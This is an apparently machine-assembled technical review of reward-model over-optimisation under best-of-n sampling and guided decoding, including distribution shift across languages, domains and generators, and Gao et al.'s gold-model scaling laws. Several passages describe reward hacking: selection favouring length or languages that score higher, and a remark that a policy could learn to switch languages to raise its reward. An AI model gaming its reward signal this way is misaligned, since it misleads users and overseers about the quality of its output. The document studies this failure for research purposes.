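# Over-optimisation of reward models under distribution shift in best-of-n sampling and guided decoding

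## Reward models, best-of-n sampling and guided decoding

A large language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations of a prompt. A program draws one of them at random, so a second run on the same prompt usually gives a different answer and sometimes a better one. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that a second learned model, the reward model, scores highest. Guided decoding uses the same kind of score while the answer is still being generated. Both methods leave the language model (called the base policy) unchanged and use extra computation at inference time, when the model is used.

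Best-of-n sampling and guided decoding often work well, but the reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. Searching for high scores therefore finds good answers as well as answers whose scores are higher than their quality warrants.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People struggle to score summaries consistently out of ten but find it easier to pick the better of two, so the standard training data for a reward model are choices between pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. Their released dataset contains 64,832 of these judgements. They then added one output layer to a language model that could already summarise. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the post and summary into a single number.

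The link between those numbers and the labellers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that choices reflect the strengths with some noise. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

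Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, on average over all comparisons, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is 0.73. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes A's score down and B's up, nearly three times as strongly. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability, the losses or the strength of the updates, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, as Lambert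 points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, which matters for anyone who hopes to use the score as a pass mark. The training pairs compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss does not fix a zero point for each prompt, and responses to different prompts that both score 2.0 may differ in quality. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The loss supports ranking answers to one prompt, but using one threshold across prompts requires separate evidence.

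### Learning a score from right and wrong answers

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can train a reward model without collecting preferences. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level arithmetic problems that is still in use, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution right or wrong by its final number. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks.

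A verifier outputs the probability that a solution is correct, and its loss is computed on each solution separately. A wrong solution with a predicted probability of 0.9, for example, has a loss of $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. The probability therefore has an absolute meaning that a Bradley–Terry score lacks, at least on problems like those in the training set. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions are labelled correct even though they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

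Later work calls this kind of scorer an outcome reward model, and contrasts it with a process reward model, which learns from labels on the individual steps of a solution. These terms are used loosely, and Lambert notes that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of one right and one wrong solution is still a Bradley–Terry model. Many systems skip the special training and prompt a general language model to act as judge. Best-of-n works with any of these scorers, since it only needs a way to rank the candidates.

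### Best-of-n in three steps

1. Draw n responses to the prompt, independently, from the base policy.
2. Compute the reward model's score for each response.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the others.

Best-of-n sampling is also called rejection sampling or reranking. It needs no training beyond that of the scorer, and its only setting is n. Compute grows in proportion to n, but each further draw raises the expected top score by less than the one before. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) aims to manage this trade-off.

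Best-of-n sampling can only return responses that the base policy generates. If the base policy solves a problem one time in five, ten samples have an 89% chance of including at least one correct solution. The user receives a correct solution only if the scorer ranks one highest.

Guided decoding uses reward scores to steer an answer while it is being generated. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, describes methods that apply these scores to units of different sizes. The smallest is the token, the word or word fragment that a language model emits at each step. RAD and ARGS choose each token by combining the language model's own probability for each candidate with a reward score. CARDS works with short blocks of text, drawing several candidate segments and continuing from one with a high score. For mathematics and code, the natural unit is a reasoning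 step. A process reward model scores the partial solutions, and a search procedure keeps the most promising few and extends them. Because an early choice affects everything generated after it, a scoring error in the first lines can do more damage than an error in scoring a finished answer. Guided decoding also requires scores for unfinished text, which many reward models were not trained on.

### Proxy reward, true reward and Goodhart's law

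The proxy reward is the score from the reward model in use. The true reward is the quality someone actually wants, such as a correct solution or a summary that a careful reader would choose. Proxies are used because the true reward is hard to observe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats it as never observed and fits the proxy to a finite number of comparisons. Experiments need a stand-in for the true reward, such as answer keys, fresh human judgements or another reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trains smaller proxies on its labels. Even human preference is a proxy of sorts for what people care about, as OpenAI acknowledges in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n.

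The difference between proxy and true reward is sometimes easy to identify. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher in 62.6% of cases, whereas human evaluators chose it in 76.4%. The score rewarded length in itself, so picking the highest-scoring summary from hundreds would tend to select a long one.

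The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a work on monetary policy that a regularity found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase, which Lambert traces to a 1996 essay by Hoskin. In best-of-n sampling, the regularity is the correlation between score and quality among ordinary outputs, and the pressure comes from selecting the highest-scoring of n outputs.

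Over-optimisation occurs when selection on the proxy reward becomes so strong that the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Many papers call this "reward hacking". A gap between the two rewards is not enough to count as over-optimisation. If the selected answers score three points higher than an average draw on the proxy reward but only two points higher on the true reward, the proxy overstates the improvement, but the user still gains. Over-optimised answers are worse than those that less search would have returned, though they may still be better than a single random draw.

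Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, though the early literature did not always separate the terms. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, wrote that optimisation against their reward model "eventually overfits". Overfitting usually means that, during training, a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. The remedies are more data or stopping earlier. Best-of-n sampling changes no parameters, yet the same reward model can be harmless at n = 4 and harmful at n = 4,000. Overfitting during reward-model training can make over-optimisation worse, but a reward model that does well on held-out comparisons can still be over-optimised, because those comparisons contain ordinary outputs and the search returns extreme ones.

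Over-optimisation is different from low accuracy, and a far more accurate scorer can be far more harmful when n is large. If a scorer assigns scores at random, best-of-n returns a random draw from the base policy at every n, so average true reward stays flat and the extra computation is wasted. Suppose another scorer ranks every pair correctly except for one kind of bad answer, which appears once in a thousand draws and always gets the top score. This scorer is right on about 99.8% of random pairs, but the bad answer wins on about 1% of prompts with n = 10 and 63% with n = 1,000.

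### Where the methods came from and who uses them

The 2020 summarisation paper relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters to raise its average score. It used best-of-n sampling as a simple way to compare optimisation targets. Selecting summaries by ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlapping words, stopped improving quality sooner than selecting by the learned reward models, and quality peaked at a markedly lower level. The paper also reported that reinforcement learning against an early reward model first improved the summaries and then made them worse.

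A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reported strong results with best-of-n after training GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Reward models trained on about 16,000 comparisons were used to select the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Part of the advantage may have had little to do with the reward model, since 64 attempts visit many more web pages and the choice among them is made with hindsight. In 56% of comparisons, judges also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators whose browsing the model had learned from.

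In the same year, Cobbe and colleagues found that using a verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Performance fell with more than 400 candidates, and they suggested that the wider search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Best-of-n has since become routine. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in 2025, it described experiments in which the model produces several independent lines of thought and a vote, a second model or a learned scoring function picks one (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*). All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-bench Verified with inference time scaling and critic model* reports that using a trained critic to choose among five attempts by a coding agent raised the share of real software issues solved from 60.6% to 66.4%.

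By late 2026, the candidates in best-of-n sampling need not be answers. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies selection among single actions of a long-running agent, with an off-the-shelf language model as the selector. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) applies best-of-n to whole teams. With 100 agents in total, independent teams of ten beat agents working alone on 10 of 12 tasks. Those tasks come with a verifier that can score every attempt. When such a verifier measures exactly what one wants, the proxy and true reward are the same, so a wider search carries no risk of over-optimisation. A learned scorer does not guarantee this. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that, with an off-the-shelf reward model on GSM8K, the score rose with n while accuracy peaked and then fell.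 *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on that benchmark.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that under mild conditions on the base policy and the reward model, properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that its answers win. The user has to choose n, however, usually without access to the true reward and often for prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. Choosing well requires knowing when sampling more answers against a fixed reward model makes the outputs worse.

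## Three ways outputs leave the reward model's training distribution

A reward model is trained on particular prompts and on responses from particular language models. Outputs can leave this training distribution in three ways. The prompts may be unfamiliar, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts scores answers to legal questions. The responses may be unfamiliar because a different language model wrote them or because they are in a new language or format. Best-of-n sampling also changes which responses users receive, even when the prompts and the base policy are the same as in training.

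The training data follow $P(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, where $P$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi$ is the policy that wrote the responses. Unfamiliar prompts change $P$ and unfamiliar responses change $\pi$, and both changes are forms of domain shift. Selection-induced shift leaves $P$ and $\pi$ unchanged, but the selected outputs follow a new distribution $\pi^{(n)}$, that of the highest-scoring of $n$ draws.

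Developers can reduce domain shift by collecting comparisons on the new prompts and responses. Selection-induced shift is harder to remove because the reward model produces it. If developers label best-of-n outputs and retrain the reward model on them, its scores change, and the next round of selection picks different outputs.

### When selection spreads a language switch

Domain shift and selection can act together, with results that are hard to spot. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages and found that reward models give systematically higher scores to languages with less training data. For example, Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open reward model, scored a response that accepted a loaded question's false premise at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. It still scored a better response higher in both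 languages.

Suppose users write in English and the base policy answers in Ukrainian 2% of the time. Suppose also that the scores of English answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of Ukrainian answers have the same spread but average 2 points higher. Best-of-16 then returns a Ukrainian answer about 17% of the time, and best-of-64 about 38%. If Ukrainian answers average only 1 point higher, best-of-64 still returns one about 13% of the time.

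The unfamiliar language causes the scoring error, and selection makes it common. Without selection, it would affect only one answer in fifty. Checking the prompts for anything unusual would not reveal the problem, because they are all in ordinary English. Nor would the usual accuracy test, because it compares two answers in the same language. Zhou and colleagues point to the same risk in reinforcement learning, where a model could learn to raise its reward by switching languages.

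### How far selection moves the outputs

The size of the shift caused by selection can be calculated using each response's score quantile $u$, the share of the base policy's draws for the same prompt that score no higher than that response. A response at $u = 0.99$ is at the bottom edge of the top 1%. For a single random draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Best-of-n returns the draw with the largest $u$. That largest value is at most $u$ only if all n draws are, and since the draws are independent, this has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the returned output's quantile:

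$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

For n = 1 the density is 1 everywhere. For n = 64 it reaches 64 at the highest reward-model score. It is below 1 for every response outside the top 6.4%, so best-of-64 makes those lower-scoring responses rarer. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy.

The KL divergence is the average, over returned outputs, of the logarithm of the new density divided by the old one. The old density is 1, so

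$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u \,du.$$

The last integral equals $-1/n$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Working with quantiles loses no information, because selection uses only the scores and does not change the relative odds of responses with equal scores.

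| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average score quantile, n/(n+1) | Share of outputs from the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 47.4% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.996 | 92.4% |

The last column is $1 - 0.99^n$. If the reward model's training responses came from the same base policy, about one in a hundred of them fell in the top 1%. At n = 64, nearly half of the responses users receive come from that sparsely sampled region.

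The KL divergence grows slowly, by at most 1.39 nats each time n quadruples. OpenAI notes in a post that reinforcement learning on summarisation typically reached around 10 nats before the true reward began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. The comparison is loose because, as OpenAI writes in the same post, "not all nats are equal", and best-of-n gains more reward per nat than reinforcement learning when the KL divergence is small.

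The KL formula does not depend on the quality of the reward model. A scorer that gave each possible response a fixed random number would produce the same 3.17 nats at n = 64. The KL divergence therefore measures how far the outputs have moved, but not whether they got worse. The effect on true reward depends on the calibration curve, which gives the average true reward at each score quantile.

For real language models, the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this after many papers had used the formula as an exact value. The calculation treats $u$ as continuous, but text is discrete, and a model can produce the same response twice. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with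 probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. Once that probability is close to 1, further samples change almost nothing, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases.

The gap between the formula and the true KL divergence depends on how concentrated the base policy is. If no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 64$, that is less than 0.01 nats, so the formula is nearly exact for long, open-ended answers. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at $n$ of about 20. Plots that use the formula can therefore overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the base policy.

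### Separating prompts from responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that changed prompts and responses separately. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested a small English-trained reward model from the OpenAssistant project on the summarisation comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, then averaged the results over the three languages.

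They measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred summary got the higher score, and expected calibration error. To calculate the calibration error, they converted each score difference into a probability that the higher-scored summary was the preferred one, sorted the predictions into ten bins by that probability, and averaged the gap between predicted probability and accuracy across the bins.

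| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2 points, while translating the summaries lowered it by nearly 7. The reward model was already badly calibrated, and translating the summaries made its calibration worse. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Even with completely random posts, accuracy fell less than they expected. This suggests that the model's scores depended largely on the summary and little on the post.

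Small changes to the summaries hurt calibration most. As the share of altered words rose, accuracy fell faster than confidence at first, so the model became overconfident. When many words were altered, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on clean English text. Translation had about the same effect as altering 15% of the words. A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), attributes the 65.69% accuracy to random word changes, but that figure comes from the translation experiment.

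The experiment used only one small model and one task, and machine translation may have blurred the differences between good and bad summaries. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports unreliable scores for responses translated into English and suggests that translation distortion may be the reason. Part of the 7-point drop may therefore come from distorted text rather than the unfamiliar language.

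LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, assuming that text resembling the training data gets higher scores. The detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.63 for translated posts. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar example as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found that the less familiar languages in their study received higher scores, which casts further doubt on the assumption.

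### Accuracy across languages

Later benchmarks use better translations. *M-RewardBench* (2024) covers 23 languages and found a significant gap in accuracy between English and the others. Accuracy was higher where translations were better and languages had more resources. Zhou and colleagues tested four newer reward models on its human-validated translations. On the chat questions, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B ranked 98% of English pairs correctly and at least 90% in every other language. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 99% to 74%. Only some of the models therefore fit Zhou and colleagues' description of accuracy as uniformly high across languages.

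Their main finding is that score levels differ between languages. When they applied one pass mark to all languages, the share of responses accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points. On the safety questions, the Skywork model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, yet it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A constant offset between languages does no harm when best-of-n compares candidates in a single language, but it matters when the candidates are in different languages or when a system accepts every response above a fixed score.

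Across languages, the reward model's average score rose with its uncertainty, measured by how improbable the text was under the underlying language model (rank correlation 0.81). Language still predicted the score after Zhou and colleagues controlled for uncertainty, so uncertainty does not fully explain the differences between languages. Within a single language, however, the more improbable chat responses mostly scored lower. Subtracting an average offset for each language closed 60.9% of the gap in acceptance rates. The rest varies from item to item, so a single correction per language cannot remove it.

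Training data in more languages helps. *mR3* (2025), a family of multilingual reward models that write out their reasoning before judging, narrowed the gap between English and other languages, and its larger versions did better. English training also transfers to some extent. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding* derived a reward from the probabilities of a language model tuned on English preferences. That reward ranked 71% of English pairs correctly, compared with 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish.

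### New domains and new generators

Accuracy also varies widely between subjects. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. In most categories, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model overall scored 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. On average, models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

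Those gaps do not measure domain shift alone, because the categories also differ in difficulty and picking one response from four is harder than picking one from two. The results still show that an overall average is a poor guide to accuracy in a particular use. Prompts also matter when choosing between reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted a reward model's usefulness in reinforcement learning much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

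*Divergent Paths* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It trained a model to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed, holding out either the agent's underlying language model or the whole benchmark. On attempts by unfamiliar language models, AUROC averaged 0.795 after training on attempts by one other model and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, AUROC was no better than an untrained encoder's, however many benchmarks the training data included.

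This looks like the reverse of LeVine and colleagues' result, where new responses did more damage than new prompts, but the two experiments changed different things. Translating a Reddit post doesn't change the task or what makes a summary good, whereas a new agent benchmark changes what counts as success. An unfamiliar prompt may therefore matter little unless it also changes the standard of quality, which can make the old scores useless.

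Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained reward models on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to questions in 14 subjects, then used the reward models to choose among 16 solutions from each of four other language models. They also tested the reward models on separate science, medical and legal questions. An outcome reward model that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict brought consistent gains in every domain tested. Training on many subjects probably helped, so the result does not show that a reward model trained only on mathematics would do as well.

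The version that wrote out a check of every step did worse. Lee and colleagues trace this partly to how they prepared the data. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the existing labels. This filtering sharply changed the mix of solution lengths in the training data, so a response could be unfamiliar to the model because of its length.

Other results show that a reward model's performance depends on how well it matches the model generating the responses. *PRM-BAS* (2025) trained two process reward models for questions about images, one on solutions from Qwen2-VL and one on solutions from its successor, Qwen2.5-VL. The first was significantly better at choosing among Qwen2-VL's solutions. A version trained on both sets still improved the results of four models whose solutions were not in its training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites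 accuracy drops of up to 7% when reward models derived from a language model's own probabilities score another policy's responses.

Replacing the base policy with a stronger one may leave fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, prompted 15 language models to check one another's answers to questions with known solutions. The checkers rejected substantially fewer of the wrong answers when the generators were stronger. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern on difficult mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Both studies used prompted judges, so they do not directly measure trained reward models.

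### Why more data from the old policy may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited training data from the old policy may not be enough for a reward model to perform well on a new policy's outputs.

Suppose the quality of an answer rises with its length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. The old policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, so the best line slopes upwards and ranks those answers correctly. A new policy writes answers of 250 to 400 words, and the same line ranks every pair of them in the wrong order. More comparisons of short answers would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

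In general, let $L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ and $L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ be the expected training losses of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs from each policy. As data from the old policy accumulate, training approaches the best parameters for that policy, $\theta^\circ = \arg\min L_{\text{old}}$. The new policy needs $\theta^* = \arg\min L_{\text{new}}$, and by definition

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\text{new}}(\theta^*).$$

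The usual estimate is inconsistent whenever the two optima differ, meaning that it does not approach $\theta^*$ as the amount of data grows.

The argument depends on Ackermann and colleagues' assumption that the reward model generally cannot represent human judgement exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both policies, and training on enough data would find them, provided the old policy sometimes produced the relevant responses. A very flexible model may come closer, but with limited data its scores are still poorly determined where it has few examples.

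Off-policy corrected reward modelling reuses the old labels to correct for distribution shift. It multiplies each pair's loss by the probability of its two responses under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. Pairs that are more likely under the new policy than the old one therefore count for more. In theory this makes the estimate consistent again, but very large weights make it noisy.

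In summarisation experiments, Ackermann and colleagues alternated between reinforcement learning and refitting the reward model, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. The win rate of a small language model against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 73.6%. The experiments provide weaker evidence about the effect of the weighting itself. To control the noise, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 1,000 into about 1.007. The method also changed which policy the KL penalty keeps the language model close to. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two.

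The theoretical argument also applies to best-of-n, since it only requires that the outputs come from a different distribution. For best-of-n, the correct weight for a response at quantile $u$ is known to be $n u^{n-1}$. At n = 64, this gives almost all the weight to a few top-scored responses. If both responses in each pair were independent draws from the base policy, the 64,832 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset would be equivalent, by a standard measure of effective sample size, to only about 62 comparisons between best-of-64 outputs.

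## How true reward rises and then falls as the number of samples grows

To find the n at which best-of-n starts to make answers worse, researchers must measure true reward at many values of n and detect small differences between neighbouring ones. With human judges, this would take a very large number of labels. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of human judges, and later studies of over-optimisation still build on their method.

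### A reward model in place of human judges

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues had their base policy write 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad mix of instructions, and they marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and scored the responses it selected with the gold model. On their scale, gold scores average 0 for a single random response and have a standard deviation of 1.

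One pool of responses per prompt is enough to estimate the result for every n, as OpenAI explains in its post. The researcher sorts a pool of $N$ responses by proxy reward and works out how often each would win in a random subset of size n. For the response ranked $i$ from the bottom, that probability is

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

With four responses and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The weighted average of the gold scores estimates the true reward of best-of-n.

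### The curve and its peak

As n grew, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold score when distance from the base policy is measured as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. If true rewards are normally distributed and the scorer is perfect, the best of n draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Since $\log n$ is roughly the KL divergence plus 1, even perfect selection gains roughly in proportion to $d$, which explains the square root.

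Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because many curves with two free coefficients can fit a single hump.

The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

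True reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, although a figure caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum gold score. True reward falls back to the base policy's level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, true reward peaks at $d = 2$, so the KL divergence there is 4 nats. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives $n \approx 147$.

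| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Best-of-16 already achieves 90% of the largest possible gain, and best-of-64 achieves 99%. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If $\beta$ were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the best n would rise from 147 to about 1,400, though a user who stayed at 147 would lose only 4% of the available gain. On a curve like this, a user who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by choosing a small n, and saves computation.

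The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large n, because its value falls without limit as n grows. Best-of-n instead approaches the highest-scoring response the base policy can produce, so the true reward levels off at the true reward of that response.

The smooth curve is also an average over many prompts, and single prompts can differ considerably from it. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. The n that is best on average can therefore be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

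### What changes the peak

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did better. With the training data and base policy fixed, both coefficients followed smooth, roughly logarithmic trends in the number of proxy parameters. The downward bend $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew, and the researchers could predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies the gold-model method to reinforcement learning for creative writing, with reward models that generate their verdicts as text. Gold-model scores kept improving with reward-model size, even when the reward model was larger than the policy. Accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict which reward models would train the best policies.

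More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Repeating a small dataset helped much less than collecting more data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to do noticeably better than guessing, although Gao and colleagues caution that other internal results contradicted this.

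They found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues found one four years later, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in gold reward closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Under the square-root law, each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less to the peak gain than the one before. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the law may not apply to collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

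Their theory explains why the gain grows so slowly. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and, in their model, reveal nothing about any others. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Selection can then do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ known responses. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, then

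$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ reaches the second term, a wider search cannot raise this limit. Since $K$ is about $\log n - 1$ for best-of-$n$, the largest useful $n$ grows at most roughly in proportion to $M$.

The theory, however, predicts that true reward will plateau rather than fall. Its ideal proxy scores each response at the expected true reward given the data, so a response about which nothing is known gets an average score and is not especially likely to be selected. A real reward model has to extrapolate to such responses and gives some of them high scores by mistake.

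Gao and colleagues compared base policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. There is no sign here that a stronger base policy protects against over-optimisation, though the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only two sizes.

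### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Gao and colleagues also optimised the policy against the same kind of proxies with reinforcement learning. True reward again rose and fell, but a different formula fitted best:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

This formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails close to the base policy. With reinforcement learning, true reward rose and fell over a much larger range of KL divergence than with best-of-n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the previous policy, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with $\log n$.

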